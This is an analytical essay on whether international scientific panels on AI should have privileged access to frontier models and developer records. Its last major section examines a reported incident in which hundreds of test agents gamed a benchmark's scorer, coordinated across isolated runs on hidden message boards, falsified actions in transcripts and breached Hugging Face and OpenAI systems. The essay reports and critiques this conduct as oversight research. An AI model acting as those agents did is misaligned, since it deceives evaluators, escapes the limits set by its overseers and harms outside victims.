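# Should international scientific panels on AI have privileged access to frontier models?

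## The two assessment bodies and what access to a model means

An assessment body is a group of scientists that weighs the evidence on a subject for governments without making policy. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is the best-known example. Two such bodies with international membership assess artificial intelligence. The United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) in August 2025. The other body is the group of experts that produces the *International AI Safety Report* (the Safety Report), a series that began after a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park, England.

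Both bodies have to judge what frontier models can do and what harm they might cause. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached, and a developer is a company that trains such models. Private firms produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to the *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), and much of the evidence on the most capable ones stays inside those firms. The question is whether the two bodies should see models and company records directly, have others run tests for them, or rely only on public evidence. The answer depends on how much the public evidence leaves out, how much access would weaken security and the bodies' independence, and whether developers would agree to it.

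### The UN Panel

In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, UN member states decided to set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting of governments and other parties, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They set the terms for both in resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which they adopted by consensus on 26 August.

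The resolution provides for 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and employees of the UN system may not serve. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered the open call. The Secretary-General recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. At their first meeting, on 3 March, they elected two co-chairs: Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

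The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI must produce one report a year, which should be relevant to policy but not recommend any, and may also publish thematic briefs. It released its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, less than four months after first meeting, so that governments would have it at the first Global Dialogue in Geneva that month. By then the members had met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. In September the Panel used *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) to announce its first thematic brief, on an incident in which AI agents being tested at OpenAI breached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The next annual report is due for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

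The Panel has few staff. The General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support it "within existing resources and mandates". The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates a secretariat that includes people from the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO. The *Preliminary Report* lists 21 secretariat members under coordination, fundraising and logistics, communications, drafting support and rapporteurs. None of the 21 has the job of testing models. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments wanted a secretariat of limited reach, with UN agencies confined to administrative and logistical help, because the agencies were competing for mandates and donor money.

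### The International AI Safety Report

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, 30 nations agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier AI through an independent international report. The United Kingdom, as host, commissioned Bengio to deliver it. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the official page for the first full edition, lists an interim version published in May 2024 and the full report published in January 2025. The second edition followed in February 2026. Because the field changes a lot in a year, the team also issued two shorter updates between the editions, in October and November 2025.

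The 2026 edition of the Safety Report lists a writing team of just over 30 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Descriptions of the report often credit it to 100 authors, but the figure of "over 100 experts" includes advisers as well. An Expert Advisory Panel, with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, gives only technical feedback on drafts. The writers have full discretion over the content, and the chair has final responsibility. The 2026 edition names China among the nominating countries, but not the United States, home to many of the leading developers.

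Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the industry reviewers of the 2026 edition. Reviewing a draft lets a company correct errors about its own model, but it does not oblige the company to show the writers anything.

The Safety Report's secretariat is split between Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. Some of the report's organisers therefore work in the same institute as people who have unusual access to the models it covers, but the report is still, in the words of its disclaimer, "a synthesis of the existing research". The UK has agreed to keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries find a long-term international home for it.

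### How the two compare

| | UN Panel | Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | General Assembly resolution 79/325 | Agreement among governments at the Bletchley summit |
| Who appoints | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The UK commissioned the chair; countries and organisations nominate the advisory panel |
| Who pays | The UN from existing resources, with voluntary contributions from three governments and a foundation | The UK provides the secretariat, with staff from Mila |
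| Staff | Coordinators, drafters and rapporteurs from several UN bodies | 14 named secretariat staff, nine at the UK institute and five at Mila |
| Subject | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military domain | Risks that arise at the frontier of general-purpose AI |
| Output | One report a year, plus thematic briefs | Full editions in 2025 and 2026, plus shorter updates |

The two bodies overlap more than the table suggests. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel. Two UN Panel members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, are also senior advisers to the Safety Report, and the UN has a nominee on the Safety Report's advisory panel. In 2026 the Safety Report's team dropped topics such as bias, privacy and copyright, partly so that the two bodies would complement each other. The Safety Report now depends more heavily on evidence about frontier models,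 while the UN Panel has a wider membership and firmer standing among governments.

Neither body has its own laboratory, test engineers or secure facility for handling a developer's confidential material, though individual members run research groups at universities or companies. If either body gained access to a frontier model tomorrow, it would have to borrow the people and equipment to use it.

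### Access to a model and access to records

Anyone can use a publicly sold frontier model through a chat product or a programming interface that lets software send it requests. Privileged access is access to a model, or to records about it, beyond what the public or paying customers get. It may mean using a model before its release or without its usual safeguards, or examining the computation inside it.

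Among outsiders, evaluators (organisations that test models) most often get such access. Examples are METR, an American non-profit, and the UK AI Security Institute. Most readers learn about a new model's risks from its system card, the document in which the developer reports its own tests. The developer decides which tests to run and how much of the results to publish, though it may include evaluators' findings.

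An evaluator with access to a model can produce new evidence by changing a test, repeating it or trying a method that the developer had not thought of. Access to records shows what the company already holds, such as internal test results, training logs, incident reports and notes on how staff responded. The results of a weak test, however, cannot show what a stronger one would have found. If a model behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested, an evaluator with access to the model could look for that behaviour by varying the test conditions. Only the records could show whether the developer had already seen it during training and what the staff did next.

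Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model responds. Outsiders can download such a model and study its internals without asking anyone. They still lack the developer's logs and internal test results, so the question of access to records applies to open-weight models as well as closed ones.

The UN Panel's *Preliminary Report* says that government experts mostly receive the testing data that developers choose to share. As an example of a test that ordinary access does not permit, it describes a tool that reads a model's internal activity to judge whether the model is being honest. It says outsiders can check such a tool on a closed model only if "trusted evaluation organizations get deeper access". That passage is about access for evaluators, and the Panel does not request access for itself there.

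### Whether "existing research" rules access out

Under paragraph 1(a) of the resolution, the UN Panel is to issue scientific assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on AI. The resolution has no clause on accessing models or company records or on commissioning tests. Whether the Panel may do any of these things depends largely on how one interprets "existing research".

On a narrow reading, the Panel may only review existing work. Any test it ordered would be new research and so outside its task, and it is doubtful whether it could use unpublished company material. The drafting history gives this reading some support. In February 2025 the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities*, which summarised early consultations, still had the Panel "initiate targeted research on capacity-building gaps". Costa Rica and Spain circulated the first full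 draft on 19 March, according to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*. That draft had the Panel "undertaking analysis" and defining research areas.

Business groups then asked for tighter wording. CCIA (2025), an association of technology and telecommunications companies, proposed inserting "building on existing research". ICC (2025), the International Chamber of Commerce, wanted the text to state clearly that the Panel "does not conduct new research". By 15 May the negotiators had a revised text that included the phrase about synthesising and analysing existing research, according to CADE's summary, *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, and the phrase stayed in until adoption. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) also read it narrowly,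 telling readers to expect analysis of existing research and no new studies.

The wider reading rests on what the General Assembly left out. It wrote "existing" but did not add "published", so the Panel could analyse a developer's finished internal evaluation or an evaluator's confidential report if somebody agreed to show it. The final text also omits ICC's explicit sentence against new research. In June 2025 the negotiators widened the Panel's contacts. The third revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) allowed the Panel to form working groups and to "consult informally with external experts". Neither provision was in the United Nations' second revision (2025). An external expert could be an evaluator who has tested an unreleased model or an engineer who helped to build it.

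The wider reading also allows delegated evaluation, in which an assessment body requests a test and an evaluator with access carries it out. The Panel could point to a gap in the evidence, and an evaluator could fill it under its own name and with its own money. The result would then be existing research when the Panel assessed it.

On balance, the wider reading is better, within limits. The power that negotiators dropped concerned gaps in capacity-building, which is fairly distant from testing frontier models, and the elements paper warned that its wording was not necessarily meant for the resolution. The business groups' comments came before the change, but the drafts do not show that they caused it. Oweke attributes the final resolution's vagueness to governments' failure to agree on more, and concludes that the Panel has broad latitude over its working methods and its relations with outsiders.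 Still, permission to consult informally is a weak basis for signing testing contracts, and a standing laboratory would be hard to reconcile with a mandate to synthesise research. The Panel can probably read unpublished research and suggest tests to evaluators, but its power to pay for and direct a test is much more doubtful. Access to raw material such as training logs or staff messages falls somewhere between these cases, because such material is evidence but not yet research.

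The resolution does not require developers to give the Panel access to anything, or member states to make them do so. The closest provision encourages the private sector, among others, to support the Panel through voluntary contributions "that are made public in the interest of full transparency". A developer's offer of free access to a model would arguably count as a contribution in kind. If so, the offer would have to be public, even if the results were not.

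The Panel's restriction to the non-military domain would also apply to any access it received. The *Preliminary Report* leaves out military uses of AI and autonomous weapons, and treats chemical and biological misuse as outside the Panel's mandate where it concerns the military domain. It does discuss the danger that non-state actors might use AI to make biological weapons, but says the Panel could not yet draw confident conclusions about the extent of that danger. The mandate would therefore cover a test of whether a model helps a novice grow a pathogen, but not a defence ministry's study of the same model for battlefield use.

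The Safety Report's team has more freedom. The report's chair and advisory panel agreed on its principles and procedures, and no General Assembly text limits it to a "synthesis of the existing research". They could probably admit restricted evidence by changing those procedures, with the consent of the governments that nominate advisers.

Any formal change to the UN Panel's terms of reference would have to come from the member states. They may reconsider those terms at the review of the Global Digital Compact during the General Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. Governments that want the Panel to have access could then propose a clause providing for it, and those opposed could propose the explicit ban on new research that ICC sought in 2025.

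## How evidence reaches a report today, and what is lost on the way

Because both bodies work from existing research, they depend on what developers and evaluators choose to publish. One example is a finding in the July 2026 report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, tested a new model called Mythos for its ability to find security flaws in software. Within a few weeks, the model had found many previously unknown flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic published an account on 7 April 2026 and gave only selected organisations access to the model. In May, Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, described its own use of the model and reported fixing 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. The Panel drew on both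 accounts for a two-page case study, released on 1 July, 85 days after Anthropic's publication.

As with a system card, Anthropic chose which tests and results to publish. Outsiders could confirm some of the results, since the people who maintain a program can reproduce a flaw and repair it. The Panel also quotes a score of 83.1% on CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in which a model must reproduce known vulnerabilities. Researchers without access to the restricted model could not rerun that test. The Panel itself introduced an error by calling the rise from 30 to 423 at Firefox a 1,000% surge, when the increase is more than 1,300%.

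The Safety Report has a longer review. Bengio and colleagues write that subject experts comment on early drafts, and that a consolidated draft then goes to the advisory panel nominated by governments, the senior advisers, and representatives of companies and civil society. The 2026 edition lists 18 reviewers from industry and about 30 from civil society. The companies include most of the large American developers, but not xAI (the maker of Grok) or any Chinese developer. The writers incorporate comments "where appropriate", and the acknowledgements name the reviewers but don't include their comments.

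A company reviewing a report has good reason to correct a sentence that overstates a danger, if necessary with unpublished data, but less reason to correct one that understates it. Readers who see only a list of reviewers' names cannot tell whether companies corrected the report selectively.

Both bodies admit that they can check little of what developers tell them. The UN Panel describes an "information asymmetry" between companies and society. Developers design most of the safety tests for their own models, and there is no standard independent testing as there is for medicines and aircraft. Assurance of safety therefore "largely depends on developer goodwill". The Panel cites the Safety Report for this passage, so the two bodies' statements are not independent. The Safety Report describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results from pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful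 or risky a model will be in practice. It adds that developers have incentives to keep important information to themselves, and that models have become more likely to recognise a test and to exploit loopholes in it.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the Panel is inconsistent, because it criticises developers for assessing themselves but rests its own claims about capabilities on "developer-produced and developer-adjacent evidence". Their examples are benchmark scores and the growth in the length of tasks that AI can do. The second example is weak because the estimate comes from METR, not a developer. The objection applies better to the Mythos case, where most of the evidence came from the company that built the model. The Panel could partly answer the objection without new access by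 stating beside each result who ran the test and under what conditions.

Some evidence reaches a report late. Developers publish only part of what they know about some matters and disclose nothing about others.

### Delay

The UN Panel reported in July 2026 that top scores on Humanity's Last Exam had risen from 8% to 45% in 16 months. This benchmark, or standard test, has 2,500 questions chosen to be hard for AI models. On 9 November, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The Panel's figure looks 29 points out of date after little more than four months.

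The two scores are not directly comparable, though. Anthropic's model could use tools, typically web search and code execution. The Panel does not mention tools, and it took its figure from a leaderboard run by Scale AI, which helped create the benchmark. Top scores had risen by 37 points in 16 months, or 2.3 points a month. If they had kept rising at that rate from May, they would have reached about 59% by early November. The other 15 points could come from faster progress, the tools or other differences in the testing, but the two published scores are not enough to determine how much each contributed.

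Testers don't need privileged access to find this out, because Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 to the public and any tester could run it without tools. Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one). If each answer took 20,000 tokens, all 2,500 answers would cost about $2,000.

The Panel's other headline figure concerns time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The UN Panel reported that the horizon for certain software tasks was doubling every four to seven months. Its chart shows 6.6 months for the earlier period and 4.6 months since October 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 20 November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

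These differences compound, so horizons grow 3.3-fold in a year if they double every seven months, and tenfold if they double every 3.6 months. The table shows how far a published horizon would fall behind after three months, and after the ten months between the Panel's July 2026 report and the one due in May 2027.

| Doubling time | True horizon after 3 months, as a multiple of the published one | After 10 months |
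|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 4.6 months | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| 4 months | 1.7 | 5.7 |
| 3.6 months | 1.8 | 6.9 |

It is less clear that progress sped up between July and November. METR had changed its test in the meantime, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The same article gives a doubling time of four months for the original plot, so the change to 3.6 months is only 10%. In a pseudonymous reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take on METR's tasks. This changed the doubling time by nearly 10% at most.

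A statistical quirk in the older tasks does not explain the fast recent growth either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, so a model's horizon could rise quickly through that range without the model improving much. But the best models already had horizons of about an hour by March 2025, and beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with task length. The November figure is therefore weak evidence of a new acceleration, but fairly good evidence that the fast end of the Panel's range was right.

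The current length of the horizon is less certain than its rate of growth. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual variation between people, would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the fastest growth rate in the table, a horizon published three months ago is out of date by less than that factor, and one published ten months ago by far more. Quarterly updates would so remove most of the harm from delay, and monthly updates would add little further benefit.

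Changes in what testers count as success can look like progress too. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could "reliably" complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. In November Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours, 54 times as long, but METR's horizon requires success only half the time. Nine months of growth at METR's rate accounts for a factor of about six. Most of the remaining factor of nine probably reflects the lower success threshold, the new tasks and the age of the evidence behind the February figure.

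Neither figure describes AI's abilities in general. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, an analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI, found that progress had clearly sped up on several measures, but warns that this may not extend to work whose correctness is hard to verify. Newsroom America reported that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

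Both bodies can already publish between their main reports. They could maintain a page of dated figures, each with its test conditions, without a new mandate or a developer's permission. Privileged access would shorten only the time between an internal result and its publication, and evaluators with access also need time to do their work. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assesses the models Anthropic had on 15 July. Anthropic published its own report in August, and METR's review followed on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July.

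Outside testing of public models is slow for more ordinary reasons. METR warns on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it has limited capacity and may skip some releases entirely. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the strongest models also began to exceed the range of METR's earlier tasks, or to cheat on them, during 2026. METR therefore needed staff and money to build harder tasks, and access to unreleased models would not have provided either.

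### Selective disclosure

A developer can publish promptly and still leave out the most informative evidence. In 2026 Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative for those conclusions, to protect confidential information that could help other developers advance faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. An assessment body could cite METR's conclusions but could not judge whether another interpretation was better.

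METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report with access to a private version and other unpublished data. It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An author who relied only on the public report in September would have learned that Anthropic considered the risk low, but would not have learned of METR's doubt about the threshold.

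Fuller disclosure can also make AI look less capable. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google had released on real work inside their companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are a strong reason not to read benchmark horizons as forecasts of what AI can do in an office. They do not measure an error in the benchmarks, because real work is messier than a test task and the companies measured it in their own ways. Naam's comparison covers changes from June to October, so some of this data may already have existed when the UN Panel published its report in July.

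Privileged access would let an assessment body check whether a developer's public summary was fair, but readers would still have to trust its verdict if the evidence stayed secret. Better publication would help more people. Developers could agree, or governments could require them, to report a fixed set of results for every model, whatever the outcome, along with the test conditions. That would settle disputes such as the one over tools in Humanity's Last Exam. It would also improve on figures like the 75% of new code that developers "reportedly" use AI to write, which the UN Panel repeats. Nobody can compare that number between companies or years without a definition of what counts as written by AI.

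Some results should stay confidential, such as instructions for exploiting an unrepaired software flaw. A publication rule does not help with these, and it is better to have a trusted outsider examine them. Commercial secrets are a harder case, because the developer that wants to protect them also decides what counts as a secret.

### What developers never disclose

Outsiders cannot tell how many findings go unreported. A company might abandon a test after an awkward result, or notice a dangerous behaviour during training and remove it without telling anyone. When AI agents under test at OpenAI breached Hugging Face's systems, there was a victim outside the company, but a breach confined to the developer's own network might have had no outside witness.

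Evidence of misuse has the same weakness. Bengio and colleagues rely partly on AI companies' security analyses to show that criminals and state-associated groups use AI in cyberattacks. Unlike the companies, outside researchers mostly cannot see what customers ask a model to do. If a company stopped publishing such analyses, the number of known cases would fall even if the attacks continued.

Faster updates would not reveal information that companies have chosen not to publish, and voluntary publication is unlikely to either. Legal reporting duties could make companies disclose some of it. The UN Panel notes that providers of high-risk AI systems on the European Union market will have to report serious incidents. But a duty that applies to systems on the market may not cover a model still inside the laboratory, and a report to a regulator may never become public.

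The case for privileged access is strongest here, and it is mainly for access to records, because an evaluator testing a model would find a behaviour the company had kept quiet only if they thought to look for it. Even with access to records, evaluators would need someone inside the company to point them to the right files or let them search freely.

### Gaps that access to models would not fill

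The UN Panel lists seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. Only one, the malicious use of biology and chemistry by non-state actors, depends directly on what frontier models can do. Even in that area, a test can measure how much a model helps a novice but not how many people would try to misuse it.

The remaining six are the economy as a whole, labour markets, the environment, the supply chain, the effectiveness of governance, and the effects on individuals and societies. Most of the missing evidence is outside the developers' laboratories. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, but Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. To explain the difference, economists need payroll records and a comparison of the two countries' institutions. Similarly, finding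 out whether a law or a voluntary code works requires studying how companies and officials behave under it.

Company data would still help with several of these gaps. The Panel says AI's economic and social effects will remain difficult to measure unless countries update their statistical systems and developers give them more access. It also finds no standard way to measure and report AI's energy and water use. Developers could meet much of this need by publishing aggregate figures on AI usage and on energy and water consumption, without letting anyone examine a model. A government mainly worried about jobs or electricity would gain more from those figures than from tests of an unreleased model.

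## What outsiders with privileged access have learned

In 2026, evaluators tested models before release and read private reports and internal records at OpenAI and Anthropic. Comparing their findings with what was already public gives some idea of what privileged access adds. The most relevant case for the UN Panel is the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents. The Panel's first thematic brief was about this breach and relied on investigators who had seen OpenAI's records.

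### The breach of Hugging Face

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line. In early July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in software. Many of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI intended each agent to work in isolation, but about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages. On 11 July around 700 of them began attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find clues about how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. The attack ended on 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off their access.

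These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), one of the main sources for a brief by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, appeared on 21 September, 70 days after the attack ended. According to the Panel's summary, it also draws on disclosures by both companies and on wider research.

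Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events from its own logs but could not tell which model was responsible until OpenAI came forward, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI had the agents' messages to one another and transcripts of their actions and reasoning text. Only OpenAI, or anyone it gave access to these records, could study why the agents had attacked.

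OpenAI gave access to three outsiders: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR published their report on 26 August. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI released its own findings the same day. The two accounts overlap because, as OpenAI acknowledges, the outside assessment informed its own analysis. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than it looks.

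The investigators changed the public account in two ways, one of which concerned the scale of the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasted METR's count with an earlier belief that one or two agents were involved. The earlier figure is imprecise, because Hugging Face had described only an autonomous system that carried out tens of thousands of actions. METR could count the agents only because it had their messages and transcripts.

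The other change concerned the agents' aim. In late July Fortune (2026) reported, based on Hugging Face's own post-mortem, that the agents were looking for answers that would let them pass the test. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked. They could already produce the right answers, but their reasoning text shows that they expected the scorer to reject any answer reached by a forbidden route. OpenAI had not implemented such a check. To prevent such incidents, a company should protect the answers better if agents want them, but METR's account suggests that it should first remove the impossible tasks.

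### The limits of the investigation

METR describes the limits of this work. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, though the original plan was for two days. OpenAI set the period they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the records they read date from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the unsanctioned message boards that agents had used during training since May, and the agents' continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

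METR and OpenAI also agreed on seven questions. Six resemble questions that METR had proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark contributed to the agents' behaviour. The questions cover the models, their instructions and their actions, but not OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage or the quality of the company's own investigation and planned remedies.

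This restriction on the questions may have limited METR's findings more than the restriction on dates did. Jackson and Ford (2026) report in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that a team at OpenAI noticed message-board activity in late May, another team found evidence of it on 27 June, and an outage of the board set off a security incident on 5 July. The last two events fall inside the period OpenAI set, but METR read almost no records from before 7 July and had no remit to ask why the staff did not stop the agents.

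For the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a sample tends to overstate how central the attack was, because it leaves out agents doing other things. On the third visit, OpenAI added a larger, overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the main message board. Jackson and Ford quote Greenblatt as writing that the team's understanding of what happened "shifted greatly" at that point. For example, the investigators had thought a recurring codename referred to a phase of a project, but it was the name of one of the most important coordinating agents.

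The final data were fairly complete for the period they covered. METR picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. It estimated from this sample that the agents in its dataset produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that it had records of a little over 90% of what those agents did. The number of agents and the main sequence of events are therefore the best-supported parts of the report.

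The causes are less certain. METR could not use the unreleased research model that ran about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated the model after the incident and said its own researchers could not use it either. So the investigators could not repeat the test with solvable tasks or a stricter instruction to see whether the attack would still have happened.

They also relied on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to do most of the reading. There were about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long and often many millions of tokens, and three people working for six days would each have had to read about 72 a day. The same model had run about 5% of the attacking agents. They used roughly $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI for the reading, and METR took no payment.

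Sol made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. It missed a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, reported nonexistent differences between two datasets, and described another episode without making clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. METR did not catch Sol lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed. The results also depended on definitions. Sol found that at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%. Still, METR thinks the work would have been impossible in the time available without AI help.

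OpenAI could redact non-public information from METR's public report and limited it to 30 verbatim snippets of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. METR also admits that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting decisions, though they stand by their substantive conclusions.

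Jackson and Ford object that OpenAI, the company under investigation, chose the investigators and what they saw. It did, but METR's account gives little sign that OpenAI steered the findings within the agreed scope. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, and the number of transcripts more than quadrupled with the last visit. The arrangement did more harm by excluding whole subjects from the investigation.

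### Which of the Panel's claims rest on the investigation

The UN Panel treats the incident as a case of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that conflict with what people intended. The claims in its summary and press release depend on METR's work to very different degrees.

| Claim by the Panel | What METR could establish |
|---|---|
| Agents got round network restrictions from May 2026 | Nothing directly before 26 June, and little before 7 July |
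| Agents communicated across runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate | About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files |
| Agents tried to hide their cheating | At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contain falsified actions, all of them small tests |
| Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems | About 700 agents took part |
| Agents compromised parts of OpenAI's systems | Some of this up to 13 July, but not the later compromise |
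| There were lapses in basic cybersecurity | Out of scope |
| Current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own | Out of scope |

METR relied solely on OpenAI's staff for its account of the events in May. Several of them told the investigators that the models had been improvising message boards since then. METR's investigation provides the least support for the claims about cybersecurity and training, which matter most to a government deciding what to require of developers. Those claims depend on the companies' disclosures and on other research.

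METR's evidence on concealment is also narrower than the claim in the press release, where the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says that training methods can lead agents to "conceal their actions". In the cases METR saw, the agents always said they were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people. The finding is still serious, because a technique that fools a scorer might also mislead a person reading the same record.

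In the same press release, Bengio says the incident was "not an isolated observation of misaligned goals". METR agreed not to examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, so evidence for Bengio's claim has to come from elsewhere. Anthropic has reported four incidents in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems during tests. These support the claim only partly, because the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, so it may not have known that it was attacking anyone real.

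The Panel's summary calls METR's investigation independent and mentions none of these limits. The press release gives the findings without naming METR. The Panel is more careful about the future in both documents. It says that it separates what the incident shows from what might happen later, and it does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is. It also labels the brief an "advance unedited version". A government official who reads only the summary would therefore see the caution about forecasts but not the limits of the evidence for the incident. The Panel could correct this in the next version by marking which claims an outsider had checked and which dates the checks covered.

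The Panel goes further than METR's evidence when it writes in the brief that agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all" for the benefit of the group. METR did find agents that ran experiments likely to ruin their own tasks so that others could learn from the result. But many of these agents had little budget left when others recruited them. In one message METR quotes, the recruiter argued that the agent had nothing to lose, because it had already seen an answer that would disqualify it. Giving up a task that seems lost anyway is a smaller sacrifice than the Panel suggests. METR also warns that Sol, which picked out and summarised many such episodes, may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

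### Whether access would have answered the critics

In October, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), two of whom had criticised the Panel's preliminary report, published *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They question why the Panel chose this incident and why it treated it as a problem of AI agents. In their view, it was a familiar failure of secure design, oversight and corporate conduct. They also object to the Panel's language about the agents, its limited attention to legal liability, and its own lack of openness.

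Which incident deserved the first brief was a question of priorities, which direct access to OpenAI would not have settled. But access did influence the choice in another way, because by September METR had published an outside investigation of this incident, which gave the Panel more to work with than a company's statement. If developers decide which incidents outsiders may examine, they also influence which ones an assessment body can write about.

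Tucker and colleagues argue that harmful shortcuts were the logical result of the system's design, because OpenAI gave the agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and left the rules weak or unenforced. METR's findings support much of this. The developers of ExploitGym estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible to exploit in the required way, and OpenAI did not check how agents obtained their answers. But the instructions clearly stated that only one method was allowed, and the agents discussed that rule at length while looking for ways around it.

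The critics would not accept the agents' discussions as proof that they understood the rule. They regard a model's reasoning text as plausible output given its training and context, and warn against reading intentions into it. The Panel notes that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour and do not imply a humanlike mind. Tucker and colleagues reply that the Panel does not keep to this definition, and the sentence about willing sacrifice supports their reply. The objection weakens METR's account of why 700 agents attacked a company more than it weakens the finding that they did so, because that finding rests on recorded actions.

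Access to the model could have helped resolve this dispute. An evaluator could have run the same agents on solvable tasks, or with an explicit ban on accessing outside systems, and counted how often they still attacked. An end to the attacks would have supported the critics' explanation, while continued attacks would have strengthened the Panel's concern about training. Nobody outside OpenAI could run these tests because the company had closed off access to the model.

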